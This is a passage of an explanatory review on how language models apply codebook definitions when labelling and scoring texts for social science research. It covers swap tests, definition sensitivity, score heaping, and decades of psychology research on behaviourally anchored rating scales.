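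*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this" in an online game. A games company might call this toxic because it insults another player and disrupts the game. It would not meet a definition of hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. A model that judges the message the same way under both definitions will be wrong under one.

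Codebooks also differ on what counts as a protest. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO excludes them. A model that labels such a rally as a protest under both codebooks has not applied CAMEO's rule.

A label prior is different from a surface proxy, but the two can overlap, as when a model chooses a label just because the label's name appears in the text.

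### Swapping the definitions

Accuracy on an ordinary task can't show whether a model used a label's definition, because the label's name and definition normally lead to the same answer. Researchers can test which one the model follows by attaching the definitions to the wrong names. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* with three labels for how one sentence relates to another. The table shows one possible swap.

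| Label | Usual definition | Swapped definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The second sentence must be true if the first is | The second sentence might be true |
| Neutral | The second sentence might be true | The second sentence cannot be true |
| Contradiction | The second sentence cannot be true | The second sentence must be true if the first is |

The test then works as follows:

1. Take a pair of sentences with a known label. For example, the first is "A woman is showing a product to three investors" and the second is "The woman founded the company." She might be the founder or an employee, so the usual label is "neutral".
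2. Give the model the swapped definitions and ask for a label.
3. Compare the answer with both versions. "Entailment" follows the supplied definition, "neutral" keeps the usual meaning, and "contradiction" matches neither.
4. Repeat this with many texts and several swaps, and count each kind of answer.

Three definitions can be matched to three names in six ways. One is the usual arrangement, two move every definition to a different name, and three leave one definition in place. A text that fits an unmoved definition can't be used to test whether a model follows the given definitions or the names' usual meanings, because the answer is the same either way.

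In one example from Mohammadi and colleagues, LLaMA-3 always chose whichever label name was given the definition of "neutral". But across four datasets, the four models tested followed the definitions inconsistently. When the definitions for this task were plainly wrong, GPT-4 declined to answer and pointed out the conflict.

A milder test replaces the label names with uninformative ones, such as LABEL_1 and LABEL_2. The model then has only the definitions to guide it, and the names don't contradict them.

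### Finding a definition and applying it

Halterman and Keith used both tests in their study of open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They worked with three real codebooks: CCC, BFRS (on political violence in Pakistan) and the Manifesto Project's scheme for sorting sentences from party manifestos by policy. With the full codebook in the prompt, the two models they examined most closely, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached a weighted F1 of 0.61 to 0.65 on CCC, 0.53 to 0.57 on BFRS and 0.15 to 0.19 on the manifestos. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, giving common categories more weight.)

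Halterman and Keith gave two models definitions copied from the BFRS codebook and asked which label each belonged to. Both models did well. But both did worse at labelling news reports when the labels had generic or swapped names, so their answers had depended partly on the names.

Another test checked whether the models could apply a single exclusion rule. Halterman and Keith added a note to a category saying that it did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added the words "And we also support elephants" to some documents. A model should reject the label only if both the note and the elephant are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly in all four combinations, with and without each addition. Both models did poorly. The rule is odd, but it doesn't contradict the label's name, so this test is more like what researchers ask of a model than a swap is.

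Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the BFRS codebook one after another. Mistral did best with the full codebook. But after the clarifications and examples were gone, its F1 rose when they also removed the one-sentence definitions and left only the label names.

Some individual errors illustrate the label prior. In the manifesto codebook, the category for expanding welfare "excludes education", but Mistral used it for a sentence supporting more money for education. In everyday language, education is often part of the welfare state. Mistral also labelled an event a rally when the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the event fit the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

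### How often models follow a swapped definition

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the swap test on the same three codebooks, using ten arrangements that each moved every definition. The table shows Mistral-7B's labelling results for 1,000 documents per codebook, averaged over the ten arrangements.

| Codebook | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Invalid answer |
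|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (8 labels) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| BFRS (12 labels) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifesto (49 labels) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

On all three codebooks, Mistral kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition. On CCC, it followed the new definition no more often than random guessing among the eight labels would (12.5% of the time). On the other two codebooks, it did only slightly better.

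The swapped definitions evidently affected Mistral's answers, but mostly by disrupting its labelling. With the ordinary BFRS codebook, its weighted F1 was about 0.55. After the swap, only 21% of its labels matched the original ones, and most matched neither version.

A larger model was not clearly better at following the new definitions. In a smaller test with 200 documents and one arrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition 24.5% of the time on both CCC and BFRS, and never on the manifestos. It kept the original label in 45% to 57% of cases.

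Part of the confusion may come from the prompts. Mishra and colleagues changed the name attached to each entry but not its text. In the BFRS codebook, some worked examples name the category, as in "This is an ASSASSINATION because the imam appears to have been deliberately targeted". After a swap, that sentence would still support the old name, so even a model that relied on the entry's text could choose it.

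### Training and examples can strengthen the old meaning

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on labelled examples, is a common remedy for poor annotation. When Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral on about 21,000 labelled BFRS reports, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82, but this gain doesn't show that the model got better at applying the codebook.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each of the three codebooks and repeated the swap test. Accuracy with the ordinary codebook improved in all six cases. Under swapped definitions, the models kept the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before, while the rate at which they followed the new definition changed by less than 4 points in either direction. Label names and definitions never conflict in the training data, so the model can learn which kinds of report get which label without using the definitions.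 A fine-tuned model may therefore keep applying an old definition after a researcher revises it.

Labelled examples in the prompt can also improve performance substantially. For each new document, Mishra and colleagues found the most similar documents that humans had already labelled and showed these to the model. On BFRS, this raised Mistral's F1 on test documents from 0.55 to 0.77. They then left out the language model and gave each document the most common label among the similar documents. On BFRS and the manifestos, this produced 74% to 93% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from the similar documents' labels.

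When every definition was swapped but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was only about 0.02. When the examples were relabelled to match, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the codebook. Mistral could therefore use familiar label names in unfamiliar ways, though it may have been copying the examples' labels rather than applying the definitions.

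### A fuller codebook

Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that good definitions are still worth writing, despite the results of the swap tests. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters read news reports and decide which of 15 actions one political actor had directed at another. The codebook draws distinctions that the label names alone don't convey. For example, a dissident announcing a hunger strike is labelled "threaten", carrying it out is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield".

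With only the label names, the four models averaged a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of F1 scores across categories) of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574. Adding examples, boundary rules and advice on easily confused categories raised it to 0.633, and every model did best with this fullest version.

The models' labels also depended on the order of the codebook's entries, which should not matter. When He and colleagues reversed the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed on a sample of 312 reports. Accuracy hardly changed (0.619 before and 0.625 after), so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. Reversing the shorter codebook changed 25.5% of the labels.

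The fuller codebook did not help when the label names changed. With generic names, the models scored 0.566 using the short definitions and 0.519 using the full version. With swapped names, they scored 0.105 and 0.081. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions and some definitions still used the original names, and the swapped prompts kept the original output examples. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of familiar meanings from the effect of contradictory prompts.

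Tai and Li have some evidence that codebook text can work without meaningful label names. They repeated their BFRS revision with anonymous labels, and the rewritten "Other" category still improved the most, so the improvement must have come from the new wording. "Other" is an easy case, though, because the name has little meaning of its own that could conflict with a definition.

### Is a perverse swap a fair test?

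A person given a codebook that defined "riot" as a drone strike would probably assume the definition was a mistake, and might ask about it or quietly use the ordinary meaning. A model that keeps the original label could be doing something similar. GPT-4's refusal to answer suggests that some models can detect the problem.

A swap is also harder than an ordinary annotation task, because the model has to suppress a dozen familiar meanings at once and write a label that would normally be wrong. Following a sensible definition requires much less, since it usually changes only the borderline cases, such as whether a strike counts as a protest.

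So a model that fails a swap test may still follow a reasonable definition. The failure does show that the name itself has some influence, which matters most when a codebook uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. The education example is a mild case. To find out whether models follow reasonable definitions, researchers have to give them several and see what changes.

### Plausible definitions from the wrong dataset

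For *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez had nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, label messages as toxic or not. The messages came from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity, hate speech or offensive language.

They first measured definition-specific familiarity, which is how closely each model's description of the concept matches the dataset's definition. They asked the model a question such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and compared its answer with the official definition, using six programs that convert texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The familiarity score is the average similarity across the six programs.

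Adding a sixth dataset gave 54 combinations of model and dataset. When the prompt named the concept without defining it, the familiarity score had a partial correlation of 0.41 with accuracy. Casanova and colleagues calculated this after removing the average differences between datasets, since some are easier than others. Within a given dataset, models whose concept of toxicity was closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. Three measures of whether the models had memorised the texts showed no such relationship.

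The correlation of 0.41 is moderate and explains only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.62. The calculation also does not control for differences in general ability between models, so a stronger model might both describe toxicity more like an expert and label messages more accurately, without one causing the other.

Casanova and colleagues then found that definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the concept. Errors that a model had made with over 90% confidence were the hardest to fix, and 20.8% of them were corrected.

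Giving models the correct definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, but it also caused new errors. Models changed their answer on 11.3% of messages, and because there were only two possible labels, each change either fixed an error or created one. The definition must therefore have corrected the answers to about 6.5% of all messages and made about 4.8% wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the human labels, which no definition could fix.

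Finally, they gave the models definitions from other datasets. With a narrow definition of hate speech, which required an attack on a group, the models labelled too few messages as toxic, falling short by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions of toxicity, the models labelled 9 to 13 points too many. The models responded to the definitions they were given, even though those definitions were wrong for the dataset.

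The models' stated confidence hardly changed, averaging 87% without a definition and between 85% and 91% with the wrong ones. High confidence can still be reasonable here, because a model can't detect that a researcher has pasted in the wrong definition, and a message may clearly fit the definition in the prompt. But this means researchers can't use confidence scores to discover the mistake.

### Why models follow some definitions and resist others

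These results appear to conflict with those of Mishra and colleagues, whose models rarely followed a swapped definition. One reason is that hate speech and gaming toxicity are both recognisable senses of "toxic", so the model can follow either by becoming stricter or more lenient while the word keeps roughly its usual meaning. A swapped definition describes an entirely different event from the one the label names.

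The two studies also measured different things. Mishra and colleagues counted an answer as following the definition only if it was the correct label out of 8 to 49 options. Casanova and colleagues measured a shift in the share of messages labelled toxic. A shift of 12 points shows the definition had an effect, but a careful human coder might have changed many more labels. Nobody relabelled the messages by hand under the wrong definitions, so we can't tell whether the models followed them fully or only partly.

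### Competing definitions on recent models

Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, many of them small. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues tested three newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026). They collected 25 definitions that researchers had used in datasets and published research, covering six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news.

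Every model labelled the same texts under each definition of a concept. A model's "definition sensitivity" is the share of texts whose label changes between two definitions, averaged over all pairs. Since any change in wording can affect a model's labels, Mamaev and colleagues also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules and measured how many labels changed. They call this the paraphrase floor.

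Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of labels, depending on the concept and the model. Paraphrasing the definitions changed 1.4% to 22.2%. For every concept and model, switching changed more labels than paraphrasing, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. These models were therefore using the rules in the definitions, and the label prior did not simply override them.

Even small differences in a definition changed the models' labels. Mamaev and colleagues compared the Global Terrorism Database's definition of assassination with the same definition limited to successful attacks, and the labels differed on 20% to 29% of texts. When they compared the database's definition with the Red Cross's definition of targeted killing, the labels differed on 48% to 64%.

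The highest figure, 61.0%, is misleading. It comes from Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, where the texts were single sentences and some definitions required facts about the news outlet. Under most of the definitions, Sonnet gave nearly every text the same label, so the figure mainly reflects changes in which label it gave to nearly all of them.

The study shows that labels change with the definition, but it doesn't show whether they change correctly, because Mamaev and colleagues had no human labels for each definition to compare them with. A model could change its labels too little under a new rule because of its prior, or it could change them too much. The researchers also asked the models what each definition required. Sonnet answered 48 of 50 questions about protest and assassination correctly, so any remaining problem probably lies in applying the rules to the texts.

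No published swap test appears to cover the strongest current models. The older results show that familiar names can interfere with definitions, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to newer models. For a researcher using a recent model, the paraphrase result may be the more practical warning, since in the worst case more than a fifth of the labels depended on how the same rule was worded.

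### Why scores bunch on a few numbers

Models also tend to favour certain numbers when they score texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to score texts from 1 to 9 on three constructs: how much fear of immigration a survey response expressed, how negative a campaign advertisement was, and how much a politician was grandstanding in a congressional hearing. The models often gave the same few scores instead of using the whole scale, which is known as heaping. Llama-3.3-70B gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

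One likely cause is that some numbers are far more common than others in the training data. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" each appear about one million times. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. If a fund has a model rate pitches on such a scale, most may get 70, 75, 80 or 85, which makes the scale much coarser than it looks.

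Different models' scores also cluster on different numbers. Licht and colleagues compared the scores of five models and found that agreement between pairs ranged from an alpha of 0.08, for two models scoring fear of immigration, to 0.90.

Heaping makes scores coarser but doesn't favour polished texts. If a researcher only needs to know which pitches are better, heaping mostly creates ties. It is a bigger problem when the distances between scores matter, for example in a regression that treats the gap between 6 and 8 as twice the gap between 6 and 7.

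### Alternatives to asking for a number

Licht and colleagues compared direct scoring with three other methods. The simplest uses the probabilities that the model gives to each number, rather than only the most probable one:

score = Σ P(s) × s / Σ P(s)

Here s is a number on the scale, and P(s) is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model gives one pitch a 5% chance of a 2, 30% of a 3, 55% of a 4 and 10% of a 5. Its weighted score is 3.7. Another pitch gets a 10% chance of a 3, 55% of a 4 and 35% of a 5, for a weighted score of 4.25. Direct scoring at temperature zero would give both pitches a 4.

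In the pairwise method, the model sees two texts at a time and chooses the one with more of the construct. A statistical procedure called the Bradley-Terry model then finds the scores that best explain the choices. It assumes that text i beats text j with probability

P(i beats j) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two texts' scores. Texts with equal scores each win half the time, and a text that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. This avoids numbers altogether but takes more work. A thousand pitches form 499,500 pairs, and even if each pitch appears in only 20 comparisons, the model has to make 10,000 of them.

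The last method fine-tunes a model on comparisons made by people. The table shows the Spearman correlation between human rankings and those from three of the methods, where 1 means an identical order. Each prompt for Qwen-2.5-72B included five examples, and DeBERTa is a much smaller model.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (Qwen-2.5-72B) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
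| Probability-weighted score (Qwen-2.5-72B) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 human comparisons (DeBERTa) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Pairwise comparison generally did better than plain direct scoring, but weighted scores usually did as well as pairwise comparison or better, with much less computation. This was the case even though the human rankings came from pairwise comparisons, which might have favoured the pairwise method. People tend to be more consistent when they compare texts than when they score them one by one, but this advantage did not carry over to the models.

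Weighting doesn't always solve the problem. Llama-3.3-70B put nearly all its probability on a single number, so its weighted scores for the advertisements were still bunched together. Weighted scores can also rank texts well but get the distances between them wrong. For grandstanding, Qwen's weighted scores ranked the statements better than its pairwise scores did, but their typical error was larger (0.29 compared with 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1).

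None of these methods changes which features of a text affect a model's score. If polished writing raises the probability of a 5, the weighted score will reflect that effect more precisely than a single digit would.

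## Behavioural anchors in human rating

Camuffo and colleagues recommend behavioural anchors to define what a model's score should mean, which better methods of extracting the score don't do. The second of their three claims is that anchors have already dealt with this problem in human raters. Psychologists introduced anchored scales in the 1960s to help supervisors rate their staff more accurately. They then spent decades comparing these scales with simpler ones, with mostly disappointing results.

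### Six ways to define a score

A behavioural anchor defines a point on a scale by describing observable behaviour, but rubrics often contain other things that look like anchors. Suppose a researcher wants to rate how well startup pitches show that customers want the product. The table shows how a rubric might define a score of 4 out of 5, or the nearest equivalent.

| Form | What the rubric contains |
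|---|---|
| Adjective label | "4 = good" |
| General level description | "4 = strong evidence of demand, with minor gaps" |
| Behavioural anchor | "4 = names a specific group of customers and shows that they already pay for a worse solution" |
| Scored sample text | A complete pitch that experts gave a 4 |
| Checklist item | "Names at least one paying customer: yes or no" |
| Item from a behavioural observation scale | "Supports claims about demand with sales figures or interviews: 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always)" |

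People disagree about the order of rating adjectives. *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (Finley, 1975) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ghiselli had people rank fourteen adjectives for job success from best to worst. They placed "satisfactory" anywhere from fifth to eleventh.

General level descriptions often just add adjectives. In the example, the rater still has to decide what makes evidence "strong" or a gap "minor". With the anchor, the rater knows what to look for in the pitch. This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it, since raters could also disagree about whether a group of customers is specific enough.

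A scored sample text is concrete, but it doesn't show which of its features the score is based on. If a sample pitch that scored 4 is well written, a rater could conclude that a 4 requires good writing.

With checklists and behavioural observation scales, the rater only reports what they observe, and the researcher turns the answers into a score. A checklist records whether something is present. On a behavioural observation scale, which the psychologists Latham and Wexley proposed in 1977, the rater reports how often a person does each thing on a list. Frequency ratings suit a supervisor who sees an employee every week, but someone reading a single pitch has little to count.

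### What was wrong with the older scales

Early rating forms mostly used graphic scales, which are lines or rows of numbers for rating traits such as integrity or leadership, with at most an adjective to describe each point. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), which reviews research on performance appraisal, reports that decades of studies found these ratings unreliable, too generous and bunched together. Many researchers attributed these problems to the form's lack of guidance.

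Psychologists named the most common faults in ratings. Halo is the tendency to rate someone similarly on qualities that are supposed to be separate. For example, a supervisor who admires an employee's technical skill might also give her high ratings for planning and leadership. Leniency means rating people higher than their work deserves, and severity means the reverse. Central tendency means rating nearly everyone as average, which supervisors may do when they hardly know the employees' work. Raters can also have different standards, so that one supervisor gives a 3 to work that another would give a 5.

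Finley explains that if a form names a trait without defining it, raters interpret the trait differently and stretch it to include characteristics that belong elsewhere on the form. Anchors, which describe actual behaviour, were supposed to keep raters to the intended trait and give them all the same reference points. They might also help raters notice and remember relevant behaviour.

This reasoning applies only to errors that come from confusion, because anchors can't stop a supervisor who knows the right score from deliberately giving another. Supervisors may inflate ratings because poor ratings would reflect badly on their own management, or because they dread explaining a low score to the employee. The National Research Council describes interviews in the US Navy in which most raters said they thought about the consequences first, such as a promotion for someone who deserved it, and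 filled in the form accordingly.

Halo and leniency patterns also aren't always errors. A team may get high ratings because its weaker members have left, and a good planner may really be a good leader too. This makes the later research harder to interpret, because most studies judged scales by whether they reduced halo and leniency rather than whether the scores were correct.

### How Smith and Kendall built a scale

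In the method that Smith and Kendall published in 1963, people who know the job supply the anchors and decide where they belong on the scale. Later researchers changed some details. Babbitt and Nystrom (1989), in *Questionnaire Construction Manual Annex*, a survey of research for the US Army, describe roughly the following steps:

1. **Collect incidents.** People who know the job describe specific occasions on which someone did it well or badly. Projects usually start with hundreds of these "critical incidents", and sometimes with more than a thousand.
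2. **Define the dimensions.** The developers sort the incidents into aspects of performance, typically between 5 and 12, and define each one.
3. **Retranslate.** A second group of people gets the incidents without their categories and assigns each one to a dimension. The developers keep an incident only if enough people agree on where it belongs. The threshold is usually between 60% and 80%.
4. **Scale the incidents.** Judges rate how effective the behaviour in each remaining incident is. The developers calculate the mean and standard deviation of these ratings, and drop incidents on which the judges disagree widely.
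5. **Assemble the scale.** Each anchor goes next to the point that matches its mean rating. Finished scales usually have between five and nine points.

Retranslation resembles a common check on translations, in which someone else translates the text back into the original language. If the incidents don't end up in their original categories, the category definitions are probably unclear or overlapping.

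Suppose ten investors retranslate incidents for a pitch rubric with separate dimensions for demand and the founders. Eight of them assign "three clinics have paid deposits" to demand, so it meets even an 80% threshold. "The founder used to run a clinic" gets five votes for each dimension, so it is dropped.

The scaling step uses the standard deviation of the ratings to catch a different kind of disagreement. If half the investors rate an incident 1 and half rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. The incident would be a bad anchor for a score of 3, because none of the investors thought it was average.

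Smith and Kendall wanted raters to treat anchors as examples, not as a list of things the employee must have done. Many scales therefore describe what a rater "could expect" of someone, and researchers call them behavioural expectation scales. A supervisor who has never seen an employee deal with an angry patient can still judge from other occasions how the employee would probably behave.

Motowidlo and Borman developed a scale for military morale in 1977 and used it to rate 47 platoon-sized units. They began with 1,163 examples of high or low morale and ended with eight dimensions. Babbitt and Nystrom reproduce the scale, and the table paraphrases five of the nine anchors for "performance and effort on the job".

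| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 9 | Mechanics find a mistake in their own work, report it, and offer to work through the weekend to meet the deadline |
| 7 | A section finishes a set of firing charts early |
| 5 | Soldiers do their jobs and keep busy but don't push for top performance |
| 3 | A repair section with a large backlog looks busy but gets little done |
| 1 | Soldiers slow down and make mistakes that cost time and new parts |

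An officer can use this scale for a unit that never produces firing charts by asking which example the unit's behaviour most resembles. But two officers may disagree about which example is closest. The anchor for 5 also reads more like a general description of a level than a specific incident.

The order of the anchors can be a problem too. In *The scalability of behavioral expectation scales as a function of developmental criteria*, Kafry, Zedeck and Jacobs tested whether a university teacher who reaches one anchor on a rating scale has also passed the anchors below it. They shuffled the anchors into a checklist and gave it to 48 students. A reproducibility coefficient of 1 would mean the answers fit the expected order perfectly. The original scales had coefficients of 0.65 to 0.81, so the answers often broke that order.

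A scale that passes all these checks may still leave out something important, because retranslation tests whether people agree on which dimension an incident belongs to, not whether the dimensions cover everything that matters in the job.

### Did the printed anchors improve ratings?

The simplest way to find out what anchors add is to have the same people use a scale with and without them. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, Borman and Dunnette (1975) did this with 23 US Navy officers who rated their subordinates. One form had behavioural anchors. The other two had none: one kept the same dimensions and definitions, and the other listed traits. The anchored form did somewhat better than the other two on three of the four measures. This is the right comparison, but the evidence is weak because there were so few raters.

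A larger study favoured anchored scales more clearly. The National Research Council describes how Campbell and colleagues collected ratings of 537 department store managers in 1973. On one form, raters placed each manager on an anchored scale. On the other, they reported how often the manager showed each behaviour, and the researchers averaged the answers. The anchored form produced less halo and leniency, and the raters distinguished better between dimensions. However, both forms contained behavioural examples, so the study doesn't show how anchored scales compare with forms that have none. The raters had also helped to develop the scales.

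The advantage was smaller when raters received a scale that other people had written. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, Borman and Vallon (1974) tested Smith and Kendall's scale for nurses at two large hospitals. Pairs of supervisors rated 24 groups of nurses with this scale and with a simpler one that had only numbers. The supervisors in each pair agreed slightly more and felt more confident with the anchored scale, but they were less lenient and separated good nurses from weak ones better with the numerical scale. Borman and Vallon suggest that the anchored scale may have performed less well because the supervisors had not helped write it, or because some of the anchors didn't fit their hospitals.

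Reviewers soon concluded that the format of a scale mattered little. In 1975, Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the evidence on anchored scales and suggested that their strength might lie more in the carefully chosen dimensions than in the anchors. In 1980, Landy and Farr concluded that attempts to improve ratings by changing the format had achieved very little, and proposed a moratorium on such research. Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. He declared the moratorium over in 2009.

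In 1991, the National Research Council similarly found that the format had very little effect as long as the dimensions and the scale anchors (which here include numbers and adjectives) were clearly defined. The reviews therefore mostly show that adding behavioural examples to an already clear scale helps little, not that a vague scale works as well as a clear one.

The National Research Council also points out a weakness in some of the comparisons. The researchers had used Smith and Kendall's procedure to find the dimensions for all the scales, including those without behavioural anchors. Because the simpler scales had already benefited from the procedure, these studies can't show whether the whole procedure is worth the effort, but they are well suited to showing what the printed anchors add.

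### Fewer errors did not mean more accuracy

Even the studies that favoured anchors leave some doubt about whether the ratings were more accurate. Researchers had no correct ratings to compare the supervisors' ratings with, so they counted signs of halo, leniency and central tendency, and assumed that ratings with fewer of these errors were more accurate.

Pulakos (1984), in *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, describes studies that found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.26 between rating errors and accuracy. Researchers who used these errors to judge the quality of ratings were, in effect, relying on a poor proxy. This weakens the evidence both for and against anchors.

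Agreement between raters is not a reliable sign that their ratings are valid. Finley cites a 1959 study in which Buckner compared supervisors' ratings of submarine sailors with the sailors' aptitude and training scores. These scores predicted the ratings better when the raters disagreed than when they agreed. One explanation is that the raters who disagreed had seen different sides of a sailor's work, so their combined ratings covered more of it.

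Researchers measured accuracy directly by having people rate videotaped performances and comparing their ratings with an expert panel's. In a 1978 laboratory study by Borman, ratings on anchored scales correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.69 for managers and 0.64 for recruiting interviewers. The National Research Council notes that these correlations are higher than usual in workplaces. They show that people can rate fairly accurately when the scale fits the job and conditions are well controlled. They do not show how much of this accuracy the anchors produced.

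### Anchors can bias a rating

Anchors can also make ratings worse. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, Murphy and Constans (1987) had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate the lecturers. The scales included examples of good or bad behaviour that occurred on the tape but were not typical of the lecturer. For instance, a mostly confusing lecturer might give one excellent explanation, and the scale might use that explanation to illustrate a high score.

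The ratings moved towards the unrepresentative anchors. Half of the participants read the scales before watching the lecture and the other half only afterwards, but the timing made no significant difference to the bias. Murphy and Constans conclude that the anchors probably didn't change what people noticed during the lecture, though they may have distorted what people remembered.

The more closely a specific example in an anchor matches something the rater has seen, the easier it is to choose that score because of the match, even if the rest of the performance belongs at another level. A vague description wouldn't create this particular risk. The National Research Council adds that raters may attend only to the behaviours on the form and miss others that matter.

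Memory may also explain why anchors helped less than psychologists had hoped. Supervisors often fill in a form months after the events. According to research cited by the National Research Council, they tend to remember general judgements, such as "mature" or "hard-working", instead of particular incidents. They may then infer from these judgements what the employee did. A supervisor who chooses the anchor about working through the weekend may simply think well of the employee, without remembering any such weekend.

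Behavioural observation scales face the same objection. Latham and Wexley argued that these scales are easier to use because the rater only has to observe and record. But *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?* argues that people's memory for behaviour already depends on the trait judgements the scales were designed to avoid.

Someone who codes a text can reread it, so distorted memory should matter much less. But one argument for anchors was that they would help supervisors remember relevant behaviour, and that benefit largely disappears too.

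### Helping to write the scale

Smith and Kendall's procedure takes a lot of work, and many of the people who later use the scale may help to develop it by describing incidents, arguing about categories and judging how good each behaviour is. Taking part could improve their ratings even if the final form contained only numbers. In the department store study, managers felt that developing the scales had helped them better understand which behaviours mattered in their jobs.

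In 1976, Friedman and Cornelius tried to separate the effect of helping to construct a rating scale from the effect of its behavioural anchors. Some raters helped to construct either an anchored scale or a graphic scale. According to Babbitt and Nystrom, taking part increased convergent validity, meaning that independent ratings of the same person were more alike. This happened with both kinds of scale, so the anchors can't explain it. Participants did not become much better at distinguishing one dimension from another.

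Later evidence was less favourable to involving raters in developing the scales. Babbitt and Nystrom, citing a 1981 review by Kingstrom and Bass, conclude that there was little support for it. Participation may help in some settings, but the studies don't establish it as the reason some anchored scales worked.

The people who wrote a rubric, like the trained coders of the credit-claiming codebook, may share conventions that were never written down. This matters when other researchers borrow the rubric, because new raters get only the anchors.

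### What training added

Early training programmes taught raters to recognise and avoid halo and leniency. But a supervisor who has learned that similar scores are a mistake may mark down an employee who really is good at everything. Pulakos cites five studies in which such training had almost no effect on accuracy. In one of them, by Borman in 1979, three hours of training reduced halo but didn't make the ratings more accurate.

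Training in careful observation reduced rating errors in a 1982 experiment by Fay and Latham, which the National Research Council describes. They compared trained and untrained raters on one trait scale and two behaviour-based scales. In a four-hour workshop, the trained raters rated videotaped behaviour, discussed their mistakes and worked out how to avoid them. Rating errors were one and a half to three times as large among the untrained raters. The behaviour-based scales also produced fewer errors than the trait scale. However, rating errors are only loosely related to accuracy.

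Frame-of-reference training is meant to give raters a common standard. Raters typically learn what each dimension covers, rate practice examples, then compare their scores with those of experts and discuss any differences. The National Research Council found that the training could help, but that its effects in laboratory studies were usually not large and might not last.

Pulakos tested whether training has to suit the scale. She randomly assigned 144 people to six groups. Three groups used behaviourally anchored scales and three used behavioural observation scales. For each kind of scale, one group received training designed for that scale, one received training designed for the other, and one received none. Everyone then rated videotaped performances that already had expert scores.

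Accuracy on the anchored scales rose most after the training designed for them, while accuracy on the observation scales rose only after the matching training. Raters also agreed more with one another when their training matched their scale. The anchored scales showed some tendency to produce more accurate ratings than the observation scales, but Pulakos warns against giving this difference much weight. No combination of scale and training was consistently best.

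These results suggest that raters have to learn how closely a performance must resemble an anchor to get the same score, and what to do when a performance resembles two anchors at different levels. Frame-of-reference training can teach this because raters see more examples and find out why each one got its score. Anchors and training partly overlap as remedies because both use scored examples, but training adds explanations and feedback.

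### Scoring job interviews

Job interviews are closer to text annotation than yearly appraisals are. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer soon after hearing it, while a supervisor writing an appraisal has to rely on memory of the past year.

Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017) report in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview Performance* that using anchored scales in structured interviews is associated with greater reliability, less bias and better predictions of later performance. Most of the evidence from appraisals is less favourable.

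But the association doesn't show how much the anchors contribute. In their review of research on structured interviews, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues discuss rating scales alongside other features, such as question type and whether interviewers may prompt candidates. An employer who writes anchors has probably also standardised the questions, which alone could make scores more comparable. To isolate the anchors' effect, researchers would have to give interviewers the same recorded answers and vary only the scale.

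### Did anchors solve the problem in people?

Camuffo and colleagues' claim about human raters holds only if people without anchors score surface proxies and anchors stop them from doing so. Research on appraisals offers little support for either condition, because psychologists designed anchored scales to solve a different problem. The halo effect comes closest to scoring surface proxies, since a general impression replaces the quality the rater is supposed to judge. But a general impression of an employee can come from years of good work, whereas a surface feature is a property of the wording.

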